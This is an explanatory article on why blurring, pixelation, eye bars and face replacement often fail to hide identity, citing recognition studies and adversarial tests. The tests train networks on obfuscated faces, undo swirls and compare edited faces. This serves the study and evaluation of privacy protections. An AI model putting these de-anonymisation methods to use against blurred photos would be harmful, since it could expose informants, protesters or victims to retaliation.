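# Why blurring and overpainting fail to hide identity in images, and how adversarial tests show it

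## What blurring, boxes and face replacement do to a picture

Face obfuscation is any edit to a photograph or video meant to make the people in it unidentifiable. The usual methods are blurring the face, breaking it into coarse squares, covering it with a solid shape, and replacing it with an artificial face. Obfuscation counts as anonymisation only if nobody can tell from the published picture who the person is. Software menus and research papers often use "anonymisation" for the attempt as well, which is unfortunate because anyone about to release a picture needs to know whether the attempt succeeded.

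People who hide faces in pictures include news media publishing crime scenes, people posting photos of civil unrest, and social media users whose photos show somebody drinking or stealing (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Restoring Gaussian Blurred Face Images for Deanonymization Attacks*). McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov (2016), in *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning*, reproduce two published examples. One is a *Guardian* photograph of a police raid on a drug gang, with the officers' faces in coarse squares; according to the accompanying article, informants and undercover officers faced possible retaliation. The other shows a victim of human trafficking in India with her face blurred. Presumably somebody looked at each edited picture, could not recognise the face and decided that was enough. McPherson and colleagues note that people generally justify such edits informally, by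 what human viewers can make out, without a defined guarantee.

The human rights group WITNESS raised the subject of visual anonymity with YouTube in 2011, and in July 2012 YouTube launched a tool that let anyone blur all the faces in a video with one click. In the announcement, YouTube's *Face blurring* (2012), Amanda Conway recommended the tool for sharing "sensitive protest footage" without exposing the activists. Conway warned that the software could miss faces because of the angle, the lighting or poor video quality, and advised users who were unhappy with the preview to keep the video private. YouTube added blurring for arbitrary objects in 2016. It still offers both functions, and its help page, *Blur your videos*, explains how to blur detected faces or a hand-drawn rectangle or oval that follows a moving object. The messaging app Signal added blurring in June 2020, during the protests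 over the killing of George Floyd. As moxie0 (2020) described it in *Blur tools for Signal*, the app blurred the faces it detected and gave users a brush for the ones it missed.

### Blur and pixelation

A digital colour photograph is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers for red, green and blue. Gaussian blur replaces every pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, one colour at a time. The weight of a neighbour i columns and j rows away follows a bell curve:

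G(i, j) = (1 / 2πσ²) · e^(−(i² + j²) / 2σ²)

Here σ, the standard deviation, sets the width of the bell. The square grid of weights is called the kernel, and the kernel size K is its width in pixels. K has to be odd so that the grid has a central pixel, and i and j each run from −(K−1)/2 to (K−1)/2. Software rescales the weights to add up to 1, which keeps the blurred face about as bright as the original.

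A user who picks only K leaves the choice of σ to the software. OpenCV's *Image Filtering*, the documentation of a widely used image-processing library, gives the rule that applies when the user sets no σ:

σ = 0.3 · ((K − 1)/2 − 1) + 0.8

PyTorch, the machine-learning library, uses the same rule, according to Zhai and colleagues. For the smallest useful kernel, K = 3, it gives σ = 0.8. Each blurred pixel then takes about 27% of its value from the original pixel, about 12% from each of the four pixels beside it and about 6% from each of the four at the corners. Zhai and colleagues treat K = 37 (σ = 5.9) as a light blur and K = 81 (σ = 12.5) as a heavy one. *Fantômas* (Todt, Hanisch and Strufe, 2022), an earlier study of whether such edits can be undone, used K = 29 (σ = 4.7).

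The kernel size makes a blur sound stronger than it is. At K = 81 the average does reach 40 pixels in each direction, but a pixel 40 columns away carries less than 1% of the centre's weight, and over 85% of the total weight lies within 25 pixels. K also counts pixels and takes no account of how large the face is. A setting that wipes the features from a face 200 pixels across does far less to one 2,000 pixels across, so a kernel size means little unless the width of the face comes with it. (Some researchers report σ alone. A blur of σ = 4 corresponds to a K of about 25 under the rule above.)

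Pixelation, or mosaicing, is simpler. The software divides the region into square blocks and gives each block its average colour. A block of n by n pixels replaces n² values with one, so a block 16 pixels wide replaces 256. In McPherson and colleagues' grey portraits of 224 by 224 pixels, blocks of that width left 14 by 14 values, or 196 out of 50,176. In a set of smaller portraits, 92 by 112 pixels, the same blocks left a grid of roughly 6 by 7.

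Published settings for pixelation are easy to misread because papers use different measures. McPherson and colleagues give the width of a block, so a larger number means a stronger edit. Todt and colleagues give the number of blocks along each side, which falls as the edit gets stronger.

Pixelation and blurring both leave much of the original information in the picture. Pixelation discards the variation inside each block but keeps the block's average colour in place. Blurring replaces each pixel with a mixture of the pixels around it, and the mixture differs slightly from one pixel to the next. A recognition model can use what is left even when a person sees only a smear. McPherson and colleagues uploaded still portraits to YouTube as video and found that its tool blurred identical frames differently, with some patches lighter and some darker from frame to frame. They could not tell whether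 YouTube had added this variation on purpose to hinder identification or whether it was a side effect.

### Bars, boxes and new faces

Overpainting covers a region with one solid colour, so nothing underneath shows through. How much it protects depends on the size of the region. An eye bar covers a strip across the eyes and leaves the nose, mouth, jaw and hair visible. A solid box over the face hides all the features but usually leaves the hair and the outline of the head. Head removal paints over the whole head or crops it out of the picture. *Faceless Person Recognition; Privacy Implications in Social Media* (Oh, Benenson and colleagues, 2016) tested this strong version by filling the head region with black or white, and compared it with a blur matched to YouTube's. The body, clothes and surroundings stayed visible in all the test pictures.

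Although a box removes more, blur remains so common partly because it looks better. McPherson and colleagues say that blur and pixelation are less jarring to the viewer than a black rectangle.

Face replacement software removes the original face and generates a synthetic one that fits the same head, without leaving a box or blur. Todt and colleagues describe two research systems that do this, DeepPrivacy and CIAGAN. Both use generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. DeepPrivacy uses the pose of the original head and the background to make the new face look natural in the picture. The aim is to change the identity while keeping details that a viewer or a piece of software may need, such as the direction of the gaze.

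The BBC used face swapping to hide the identities of recovering alcoholics in a documentary on Alcoholics Anonymous, broadcast in December 2022. It describes the work in Partnership on AI's *How the BBC used face swapping to anonymize interviewees* (2024). The producers feared that blur would make the interviewees look like suspects and hide their emotions. Viewers saw a caption about the altered faces whenever an interviewee appeared. The crew had to film all the key interviews on one day under identical conditions, and one man's beard caused extra work. The BBC considered the result a success because people who needed privacy could speak on screen with visible feeling. It left open the safety question of whether a generated face might look too much like a real person, including the interviewee.

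### How software puts a name to a face

*CipherFace* (2025), a paper on encrypted face matching, describes the usual four stages of a face recognition system. The software detects the face in the picture, then aligns it by turning and scaling it to a standard position. A neural network converts the aligned face into an embedding, a list of numbers (128 in one common model, 4,096 in another). The network is trained to produce similar embeddings for photos of the same person, so the last stage compares two faces by measuring how close their embeddings are.

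Blurring a face or covering it with a box may well stop software from detecting it, but this doesn't protect anyone from a determined attacker, who can draw a rectangle around the head by hand. Oh and colleagues assume that the attacker has already located every head. So a phone's failure to find a face in an edited picture is weak evidence that the picture is safe.

To name an unknown person, the system needs a gallery, the set of labelled photos against which it compares the unknown one. Researchers call the unknown photo the probe or the query. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes the standard search: the software computes the similarity between the query's embedding and every embedding in the gallery, then ranks the gallery from most to least similar. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

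cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing to do with each other. Adding a person to the gallery takes one labelled photo and no new training, as *DiffMI* (2025) points out, and this is part of why galleries can grow so large. In a test for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, worked with 26.6 million photos of 12.3 million people.

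Some tests on obfuscated faces use a simpler design. McPherson and colleagues trained a network to sort pictures directly into a fixed set of names, 40 in one experiment and 530 in another, so it could not identify anyone outside that set.

### What an accuracy figure means

Suppose a manager has a leaked photo of one of the firm's 40 employees with the face blurred. Software compares the photo with the staff portraits and ranks all 40 names by similarity, putting the right one third. This search counts as a failure when measuring top-1 accuracy (or rank-1 accuracy), the share of searches that rank the right name first. It counts as a success for top-5 accuracy, the share that rank the right name among the first five. A list of five people to question may be enough for the manager to identify the employee.

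Chance level is the score that blind guessing would get. With 40 people, it is 1 in 40, or 2.5%, for top-1 and 12.5% for top-5. With the 530 celebrities in the larger experiment by McPherson and colleagues, it is 0.19% and 0.94%. "Ten times better than chance" for top-1 therefore means 25% in the first case and about 2% in the second, so readers need the gallery size to interpret such a claim. If some people appear more often than others, always naming the most frequent person can beat the equal-odds figure. Oh and colleagues compare their system with this strategy, which scored 1.04% on one division of their photos and 4.65% on another.

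The manager's search is a case of closed-set identification, in which the person is certain to be in the gallery. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Hanisch, Todt and colleagues, 2023) defines open-set identification as the case where the person may be unknown to the system. If the blurred figure were a visitor, the ranking would still have a name at the top, but it would be the wrong one. In police work, such an error can lead to a wrongful arrest, as *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues, 2026) points out. NIST, the same US standards institute, contrasts an airport gate, where the traveller should be in the database, with a casino's search for compulsive gamblers, where the typical visitor should not be.

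Systems usually handle the open-set problem with a threshold, a minimum similarity below which the software returns no name. Pangelinan and colleagues tested this on police mugshots that they had blurred or reduced to a few pixels. As the images got worse, a threshold tuned on clear photos accepted fewer of the people who were in the gallery, eventually under 2%. The researchers then ran ten separately trained copies of one recognition model and accepted a name only if all ten put it first. On faces reduced to 14 by 14 pixels, with one gallery photo per person, the ten copies agreed on a name for about 28% of the people who were in the gallery, and that name was right at least 97% of the time. They also agreed on a name, necessarily a false one, for about 2% of the people who were not in the gallery. The low acceptance rate, which could be mistaken for strong privacy, had come largely from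 the decision rule, and much of the identifying information was still in the pictures.

Hanisch and colleagues prefer closed-set tests because they are easier for the attacker. They argue that a protection method should be tested against the hardest realistic case, and that an attacker can often shorten the list of candidates with other information, such as a device identifier. A shorter list also contains fewer lookalikes the person could be mistaken for. The manager, for example, knows that the picture comes from one office and only has to compare it with the faces of people there, not with 12 million faces.

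McPherson and colleagues tried to identify faces that YouTube had blurred by looking at them, and report that they were "at a complete loss". An editor would probably have done no better and would have released the pictures. But an attacker may notice that a face is blurred and guess the method, or may run the same public tool over thousands of labelled portraits to learn its effects. Relatives and colleagues may also recognise details outside the face. UK Data Service's *Anonymisation for image, audio and video data*, a guide for researchers who share recordings, warns that distinctive clothing, uniforms and recognisable places can identify people after the obvious identifiers have been removed. Adversarial evaluation is an attempt to measure protection against opponents who know about the edit and adapt to it. Evaluators ask who could recognise the person, what they know about the edit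 and which other photos they have, rather than whether the face looks unrecognisable to an editor.

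## Why a face that people cannot recognise can still be matched

*Pixelating Familiar People in the Media* (Demanet, Dhont and colleagues, 2007) points out that a journalist who judges a masked picture by eye usually doesn't know the person in it. The mask has to fool relatives and colleagues, who know the face well and can recognise it even in a very poor picture.

### What viewers recognise through a mask

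In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Pixelation and Blurring on Masking the Identity* (2001), Lander, Bruce and Hill used short television clips of famous people, pixelating the faces in one experiment and blurring them in another. Viewers still recognised some of the faces, and did better with moving clips than with stills. Demanet and colleagues report that viewers in the pixelation experiment identified 55% of the famous people when 10 blocks spanned the face, and 78% when 20 did.

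Those clips also showed hair, glasses and shoulders, which may have helped. To find out how much such things matter, Demanet and colleagues collected photos of 90 famous and 90 unknown people, all showing the head and upper body on a white background. They pixelated the face alone, the face and hair, or the whole person, leaving 20, 14 or 8 blocks across the face from ear to ear. Thirty-seven volunteers saw each person once, for three seconds, and had to give a name or an equally specific fact, such as a film role, so "actor" did not count. Afterwards the volunteers saw the clear photos of the celebrities, so the researchers could leave out anyone a volunteer did not know.

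With only the face pixelated, the volunteers identified at least 45% of the people they knew, even when the face was only 8 blocks across and they had no list of candidates. Covering the hair as well made a clear difference at 8 blocks but none at 20. Presumably people rely on hair and clothes when the face is hard to make out. Pixelating the whole person at the coarsest setting worked best, but it did not prevent all recognition. Demanet and colleagues suspect that their test understates the problem, because press photos often show people from head to toe and because clothes may help more in recognising a friend than a celebrity.

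In *Masking the identities of celebrities and personally familiar individuals* (2017), 31 students tried to recognise 10 celebrities and 10 fellow students from pixelated faces and from voices with an altered pitch. Students still recognised some faces at the strongest pixelation, whereas the strongest voice change eliminated recognition. The researchers had expected the masks to hide fellow students less well than celebrities, but found no difference, possibly because of the kind of acquaintances they chose. The result does not show how well a spouse or sibling would recognise a masked person.

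Strangers with a photo to compare find the task harder. Morris, Newman and colleagues (2021), in *Do You Know You Are Tracked by Photos That You Didn't Take*, gave 102 online participants a reference photo of a man or a woman and asked them to find that person in pictures of 4 to 10 people, or to enter 0 if they were unsure. The shares who found the right person were:

| Face in the picture | Man | Woman |
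|---|---|---|
| In clear view | 70% | 74% |
| Blurred | 21% | 32% |
| Replaced by another face | 16% | 23% |

Replacement hid identity a little better than blur, but each of those figures comes from a single photo. Participants also guessed a good deal, since 44% gave a wrong answer when the man was not in the picture. A random pick among 4 to 10 faces is right 10% to 25% of the time, so the scores for replaced faces may reflect hardly any real recognition. Morris and colleagues think a blur helps searchers by showing them which face to examine. A replaced face gives no such hint, and only 32% of participants suspected editing in a photo with a swapped face, compared with 45% for an untouched photo.

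### Pictures that software reads better than people do

*Forbes* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to edit photos of faces so that people cannot recognise them but software can. The method averages the colours in a face over a coarse grid, warps the image, adds noise patterns and shifts the colours. It then adjusts the settings until a recognition network computes nearly the same embedding for the edited picture as for the original. Fifteen volunteers matched each edited face to one of five candidate photos, so guessing would have been right 20% of the time. They chose correctly for 84% of faces with an ordinary blur and 76% of pixelated ones, but for only 24% of those edited with this method. The network could still tell whether two photos edited this way showed the same person 98.7% of the time, compared with 99.8% for clear photos and 50% for guessing.

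This shows that human and machine recognition can differ almost completely. It is much weaker evidence about everyday blurring, because Kim and colleagues tuned the pictures to the same network they tested. With random settings, the network's accuracy fell to 56%.

Orsten-Hooge, Baragchizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Automated Identity Masking (AIM) Methods with Human Perception*, found a gap with a mask that nobody had designed for machines to see through. They wanted to hide drivers' faces in research videos. Their 160 students first studied portraits of about 20 drivers and then watched five-second clips of 41 drivers, saying for each whether they recognised the person. Each student saw either clear clips or clips with one of eight masks, none of them a simple blur or pixelation. The researchers scored the answers with a standard measure from psychology:

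d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

A hit is a "yes" to a driver the student had studied, a false alarm is a "yes" to a stranger, and z converts each rate into a position on the bell curve. A d′ of 0 means the viewer cannot tell the two groups apart. The students scored 1.11 on clear clips, equivalent to about 71% correct for a viewer who favours neither answer. They scored 0.32, or about 56%, when a mask called Facial Action Transfer laid an artificial face over the driver's. A face recognition network compared the same masked clips with the portraits and gave the matching pair a higher similarity score than a non-matching pair 85% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

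Another mask in the study reduced the picture to its edges. The network scored 52% on it, barely better than guessing. Inverting the mask's colours, as in a photographic negative, raised the score to 79%. A negative contains the same information as the positive, and anyone can turn one into the other. The 52% therefore reflected the limits of this particular network and did not show that the mask had removed the drivers' identity.

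Software isn't always much better than people at matching edited faces. McPherson and colleagues suggested in 2016 that humans may no longer be the "gold standard" for extracting information from pictures. Todt and colleagues tested this by asking 98 people whether an edited face and a clear face belonged to the same person. Three recognition networks compared the same pairs after another network had tried to restore the edited faces. The networks did better on most edits, but usually only slightly, and these small differences mean little because each edit was tested on eight pairs of images.

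### Telling people apart takes little information

It is easy to assume that software must recover a clear face before it can name anybody. In fact naming someone from a list takes far less information than restoring the picture. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and each well-chosen question halves the list of candidates. To pick one person out of 530, the number of celebrities in McPherson and colleagues' larger experiment, takes

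log₂ 530 ≈ 9.05 bits

or a little over nine such questions. For the 12.3 million people in the US government test described earlier it takes about 24, and for everyone on Earth about 33.

The strongest pixelation reduced each celebrity portrait to 196 grey values. Each value takes 8 bits in an ordinary image file, so the pixelated face can hold up to 196 × 8 = 1,568 bits. Most of these don't help an attacker identify the person, because neighbouring blocks tend to have similar values and much of the variation comes from the lighting, the expression and the angle of the head. But the attacker needs only about nine useful bits. Ten independent differences that each split the list in half, such as a high or low hairline or a wide or narrow jaw, would be enough in principle.

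Restoring the original is much harder because it means finding all 50,176 original values, and a huge number of different portraits would give the same pixelated picture. Nobody can tell from that picture alone which portrait was the original, yet McPherson and colleagues trained a network that ranked the right name first for more than half of such pictures.

The bit count shows that a picture can look too coarse to recognise and still have ample room to encode an identity. An attacker might still fail, because the surviving information could be useless for identification. According to McPherson and colleagues, the attacker does not need to know which features identify the person, because a network trained on edited faces labelled with names learns to find them.

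There is also a simple reason why an attacker can compare edited faces with each other and skip restoration. Blurring and pixelation both work by averaging. If B stands for the edit, and x and y are clear photos of two people, then (apart from rounding)

B(x) − B(y) = B(x − y)

Subtracting one blurred face from another gives the same result as blurring the difference between the clear faces. Blurring therefore makes two people indistinguishable only if the averaging removes everything that sets them apart. Differences in face width or eye socket depth remain after a moderate blur, and an attacker can look for them by blurring the gallery photos in the same way.

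### What survives a blur

It is possible to calculate which details a Gaussian blur wipes out. Any picture can be broken down into patterns of regular light and dark stripes, some broad and some narrow. Let P be the period of such a pattern, the distance in pixels from the middle of one dark stripe to the middle of the next. A blur with standard deviation σ keeps this fraction of the pattern's contrast:

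exp(−2π²σ² / P²)

For the light and heavy blurs from the previous section (K = 37 and K = 81), the formula gives:

| Period of the pattern | Contrast left by the light blur, σ = 5.9 | Contrast left by the heavy blur, σ = 12.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 pixels | 96% | 83% |
| 64 pixels | 85% | 47% |
| 32 pixels | 51% | 5% |
| 16 pixels | 7% | 0.0006% |

Suppose that the light and dark stripes differ by 100 grey levels, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. After the heavy blur, a pattern with a period of 64 pixels still has a difference of 47 levels, which is plain to see. At a period of 32 pixels about 5 levels remain. A viewer may not notice them, but software reads the numbers directly. At 16 pixels the difference is 0.0006 of a level, and because image files store whole levels, rounding erases it. (The formula assumes a complete bell curve. Real software cuts the curve off at the edge of the kernel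 and leaves slightly more, though still far less than one level.)

On a real face, the two eye sockets and the lighter bridge of the nose between them form a pattern of this kind. If the face is 200 pixels wide, the eyes are roughly 90 pixels apart, and the heavy blur preserves about two thirds of the pattern's contrast but removes eyelashes and fine wrinkles. If the face is ten times as wide, the same blur preserves over 99% of the pattern's contrast.

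The human rights researchers anlen and Ivens (2026) write in *AI Can Rebuild Blurred Faces, So How Do We Protect People Now?* that blurring "was designed for human eyes, not machine vision." Demanet and colleagues note that fine detail, which psychologists call high spatial frequencies, helps people recognise faces and that blur removes some of it. Pixelation also removes fine detail, and it adds false detail in the hard edges of the blocks. Viewers have to see past these edges, whereas a network trained on pixelated faces can learn to ignore them.

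### Undoing the edit and filling in the gaps

An attacker who does want a clear face can get closer to one by inversion or reconstruction, which Todt and colleagues distinguish. Inversion undoes the operation that obscured the face and can recover the exact original. Reconstruction fills in missing parts using what faces have in common. For example, most people's eyes match in colour, so the colour of a visible eye is a good guide to that of a hidden one. A reconstructed face always differs somewhat from the original. Networks trained to restore faces generally combine the two processes.

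Todt and colleagues included a block shuffle in their tests as a deliberately easy edit to reverse. They cut each portrait into 49 squares, each 32 pixels wide, and rearranged them in the same order every time. The shuffle keeps every pixel, so an attacker who can run the same edit on other photos can see where each square ends up and move it back, without trying all of the about 6 × 10⁶² possible orders. Recognition networks did about as well on the restored portraits as on clear photos. Using a new order for every picture would block this method, but an attacker could still try to reassemble the squares like a jigsaw puzzle.

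Pix2Pix, a general-purpose network that earlier researchers had used to restore obfuscated faces, failed to restore shuffled ones. Its layers process small neighbourhoods of pixels, whereas the shuffle moves squares right across the picture. Todt and colleagues' own network, which had a layer connecting distant parts of the picture, largely succeeded, but a version without that layer failed. An evaluator who had tried only Pix2Pix might well have approved the shuffle, even though it removes nothing from the picture.

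The best-known real case of inversion comes from a police investigation into a man who had appeared in more than 200 images of child sexual abuse with his face twisted into a spiral. A swirl effect rotates each point of the picture around a centre, by an angle that depends on the point's distance from that centre. Rotating each point back by the same angle undoes the effect, apart from a slight loss of sharpness where points fall between pixels. According to INTERPOL (2008), computer specialists at Germany's federal police worked with INTERPOL's own specialists to produce identifiable images. The forensics expert Hany Farid, describing what appears to be the same case to anlen and Ivens, said investigators had simply reversed the effect with the software that had created it.

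After unswirling the face, police still needed people who knew the man to identify him. According to Macintyre (2007), in *Interpol in appeal to find prolific child abuser*, INTERPOL had already searched through its 186 national offices without identifying him. On 8 October 2007 it published the original and unswirled photographs together, and more than 350 people responded with possible leads, according to a case study by the UN telecommunications agency ITU. Five sources on three continents supplied the information that identified him, and Thai police arrested him on 19 October.

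Blur lies between a swirl and a real loss of information. In principle, software can invert it by dividing the contrast of each pattern by the fraction that the blur left. After the heavy blur, this means roughly doubling the contrast of patterns with a period of 64 pixels, which is easy. Patterns with a period of 32 pixels need a factor of about 20, which also magnifies camera noise and rounding errors. At 16 pixels the factor would be about 170,000, and the file has nothing left to magnify. Any detail that fine in a restored face, like any detail inside a pixelated block, has to be reconstructed from what the network has learned about other faces.

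Blur destroys some of a picture's detail for everyone and leaves the rest open to anyone, without a key. It is therefore misleading to think of blur as weak encryption, because proper encryption keeps every detail for whoever has the key. anlen and Ivens make that comparison, and write that the code has been cracked or is about to be. Better software will make better use of the detail that is left, but it cannot bring back a scar that rounding has erased and that appears in no other photo.

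### Why some edits are reversible

Todt and colleagues compared 15 edits and found that one reason some could be reversed was that they hid the identifying information without removing it. Shuffling only moves the information around, so it can be reversed. Blur and pixelation average it, which leaves enough for a partial reconstruction. The edits that held up best replaced the face with a synthetic one or with a blend of the original and nine other people's faces.

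The other main cause was that the edit had left part of the face alone. An eye bar clearly does this, since every part of a face helps to identify people. An edit called DP Snow does it less obviously, by turning a random half of the pixels grey, so that the image looks like heavy snow on an old television. It has a formal privacy guarantee, but the guarantee applies to single pixels rather than people. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, so software can make a good estimate of a grey pixel from an intact one beside it. Nearly every grey pixel has an intact neighbour, because the chance that all eight of its neighbours are grey too is only 1 in 256.

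The failure of Gaussian noise to hide a face is better explained by the fact that random errors cancel out when averaged. In the test by Todt and colleagues, the noise had a standard deviation of 200 grey levels, enough to swamp any single pixel. Averaged over a square of 16 by 16 pixels, its standard deviation shrinks by a factor of 16, to roughly 12 levels. On a portrait 224 pixels wide, this gives a grainy picture of 14 by 14 values, the same grid that pixelation left of the celebrities. Todt and colleagues again attribute the failure to an edit that does not change every pixel, but that can't be quite right, because by their own description the noise adds a random amount to every colour value in the picture.

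## Testing with recognition models trained on obfuscated faces

Recognition software may score low on blurred faces because the blur removed what identifies people, or because the software was trained only on clear photos. An evaluator can find out which by training the software on faces with the same blur and repeating the test. In one of the experiments below, this raised the score from 0.7% to 81%. Before looking at any score, readers should therefore ask how much the evaluator assumed the attacker knew about the edit.

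### What the attacker knows

Hanisch and colleagues describe three attackers, following research on disguised voices. The ignorant attacker is unaware of the edit and uses software built for clear photos. The semi-informed attacker knows the method, for example Gaussian blur, but not the settings. The informed attacker knows both, including the kernel size. Studies of faces often use a simpler pair of terms, naive and parrot recognition. In naive recognition, the evaluator tests with a model trained only on clear images. In parrot recognition, the evaluator trains the model on images obfuscated in the same way, or at least puts such images in its gallery.

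Defenders should assume that the attacker knows how an image was obfuscated. Hanisch and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs's principle, a 19th-century rule that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An ordinary blur has no key, so an attacker who knows its method and settings knows everything about how it works. Both are easy to learn. Editing tools are public, and some organisations release their obfuscation code with their pictures, as Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Privacy Blur*. Anyone can measure the blocks in a pixelated picture. McPherson and colleagues measured blocks of 12 pixels over the officers' faces in the *Guardian* photograph of the police raid. They did not need the settings for YouTube's blur because they could upload any labelled portrait and get it back blurred.

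Mahloujifar and colleagues at Meta object that the trained attacker is less realistic, since there may be no set of similarly obfuscated pictures labelled with the right names. That may be true of an unusual edit made with private software. For a standard blur, the attacker can make the set by blurring clear photos of the candidates, and employers, police forces and social networks have plenty of those. If the evaluator overestimates what the attacker knows, the picture is simply safer than the test suggested. Underestimating it is worse, because nobody can recall a published picture.

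There is also a mathematical reason to distrust naive tests. Mahloujifar and colleagues treat each person as a distribution of pictures, made up of all the photos that a camera might take of that person from different angles and in different light. Two people are hard to tell apart if their distributions overlap a lot. Let P and Q be the distributions for two people, B(P) and B(Q) the same distributions after an edit B, and D a measure of how much two distributions differ. (Mahloujifar and colleagues use one called Rényi divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical.) For any edit,

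D(B(P), B(Q)) ≤ D(P, Q)

so no edit can make two people easier to tell apart. If the edit never turns two different pictures into the same one, the two sides are equal, and a perfect recogniser would do as well on edited photos as on clear ones. Reversing the colours is an edit of this kind. So is a Gaussian blur before the software rounds the results, and yet a recogniser trained on clear photos may fail on it completely. Rounding destroys the finest detail in a real file, so some protection is possible in practice, but a naive score gives no idea how much. A trained recogniser at least sets a minimum, since whatever it can identify must still be in the picture.

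### The first parrot test

Newton, Sweeney and Malin introduced the terms naive and parrot recognition in *Preserving Privacy by De-identifying Facial Images* (2003), a technical report that they developed into a journal article in 2005. They drew 200 frontal portraits at random from a US Army collection, one per person, so chance level was 0.5%. Their recogniser was Eigenfaces, the standard baseline of the time. It represents each face as a mixture of typical patterns of light and dark and matches it to the gallery face with the most similar mixture. They obfuscated only the unknown pictures in the naive test, and the training photos and gallery as well in the parrot test.

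| Edit | Naive recognition | Parrot recognition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Bar over the eyes | 2% | 100% |
| T-shaped mask over eyes and nose | 1% | 100% |
| Pixelation | 99% | 100% |
| Whole face blacked out | 0% | 0% |

Anyone who ran only the naive test would have approved the eye bar. When the gallery portraits are unobscured, the bar makes the unknown picture differ from all of them, including the correct match. When every portrait has the same bar, the bar no longer sets the unknown picture apart, and the software compares the rest of the face.

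The scores of 100% are less impressive than they look, because the unknown pictures and the gallery pictures were the same photographs. Two copies that went through the same edit came out identical, so software would match them unless the edit also made different people look the same. Newton and colleagues chose this design to keep the ordinary errors of recognition software out of the comparison. (With a second photo of each person, taken within five minutes but with a different expression, Eigenfaces scored above 70% on clear pictures instead of 100%.) The experiment showed that the 200 portraits remained distinct after bars or pixelation were added, but not whether software could recognise a masked person in a new photo.

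Newton and colleagues also tried the opposite arrangement, which they called reverse recognition, comparing clear unknown pictures with an obfuscated gallery. An attacker with a clear photo of someone could use this method to search for that person in an archive of obfuscated pictures. For most edits the scores were the same as in the naive test, but random noise was an exception. When random values replaced 9,000 of each portrait's 13,266 pixels, at the same positions in every portrait, naive recognition was right 1% of the time and reverse recognition 70%.

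### Training on some photos and testing on others

In 2016, McPherson and colleagues obfuscated collections of labelled photos, trained neural networks on some of them and tested the networks on other photos of the same people. They trained a separate network for each way of obfuscating the photos. The larger collection contained 66,033 photos of 530 celebrities, taken from online articles and converted to greyscale. They set aside ten photos of each person for testing, which left about 115 per person for training.

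With blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, the network ranked the right name first for 57.6% of the test photos and among the first five for 72.2%. Random guessing would have scored 0.19% and 0.94%. On clear photos, a network of the same design scored 75.5% and 86.1%, so the coarsest pixelation reduced first-choice accuracy by only about a quarter. McPherson and colleagues used a simple network and expected a more advanced one to do better.

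The other faces came from a laboratory collection with ten portraits of each of 40 people. McPherson and colleagues turned the portraits into videos, blurred them with YouTube's tool and extracted five frames per portrait. The trained network ranked the right name first for 57.8% of the blurred frames, compared with 95% for clear portraits and 2.5% for guessing. The right name was among its top five for 85.8% of the blurred frames.

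Both experiments were closed-set tests, so they do not show how the networks would perform on people who were not in the training data. The celebrity network was also trained on far more photos per person than an attacker is likely to find of a private individual, although eight training portraits per person were enough for the smaller group.

The test on the 40 faces was also small, with 80 portraits, two per person. Each portrait had five frames, for a total of 400, but frames of the same portrait are nearly identical and add little evidence. Treating the 80 portraits as a random sample gives a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, so the true rate for the YouTube blur could be nearer 47% or 69%, both far above the 2.5% expected from guessing. The small sample probably also explains why the network did slightly better on portraits from the same collection with 16-pixel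 blocks (96.25%) than on clear ones (95%), a difference of one portrait.

### Encrypting only part of a picture

McPherson and colleagues also tested P3, a scheme for sharing private photos on social networks that do not accept encrypted files. P3 works with JPEG, a format that divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block with 64 numbers, one for its average brightness and 63 for patterns, from coarse to fine. P3 moves the average and any pattern number above a chosen threshold into a small encrypted file, and puts the threshold value in their place in the public version. Friends with the key can combine the two files into the original, while everyone else sees only rough outlines.

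The designers of P3 recommended thresholds between 10 and 20. They ran a naive test, using standard software to detect and recognise faces in the public pictures, and concluded that P3 protected privacy because the software failed. Networks trained on the public pictures identified 40% of the celebrity photos at a threshold of 20 and 31% at a threshold of 10. At a threshold of 1, the strictest setting, they still identified 17%, about 90 times chance.

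The public file leaked enough information that nobody had to break the encryption. Even at a threshold of 1, any pattern number that was zero in the original stays zero, so the public picture still shows which patterns occur in each block and roughly where the face has edges. The hidden numbers are also related to the visible ones, and according to McPherson and colleagues, a trained network exploits this relationship.

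### Repeating the test with stronger networks

Liu, Lin and Chen (2018) used the same procedure in *Distribution Discrepancy Maximization for Image Privacy Preserving* to compare common edits with their own encryption method. On the 530 celebrities, their network was 44% accurate for pixelation with about six blocks across the picture, 41% for blur and 23% for P3 at its strictest setting. Blurred faces were often still identifiable among many more people. FaceNet, a well-known recognition network, identified 52% of them in a collection where chance was 0.0095% (roughly 10,500 people) and 54% in another with nearly 6,000 people.

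The most informative comparison of attackers is by Hao, Güera and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Analysis of Face Obscuration*. They used 106,863 photos of the same 530 celebrities, resized to 128 by 128 pixels, and kept a fifth of them for the test. Besides an unaware attacker and a fully informed one, they included an attacker who had prepared for the wrong edit. To attack Gaussian blur, for example, they trained this network on clear photos, pixelated photos and photos with a median blur, which gives each pixel the middle value of its neighbourhood. These are the scores for one of their two network designs, VGG19:

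| Edit | Trained on clear photos | Trained on other edits too | Trained on the same edit too |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 89% | 89% |
| Gaussian blur, K = 35 | 0.7% | 15% | 81% |
| Pixelation, 15-pixel blocks | 0.4% | 0.8% | 65% |
| Pixelation, 35-pixel blocks | 0.4% | 0.4% | 37% |
| P3, threshold 10 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 68% |
| Scrambling | 0.2% | 0.4% | 78% |

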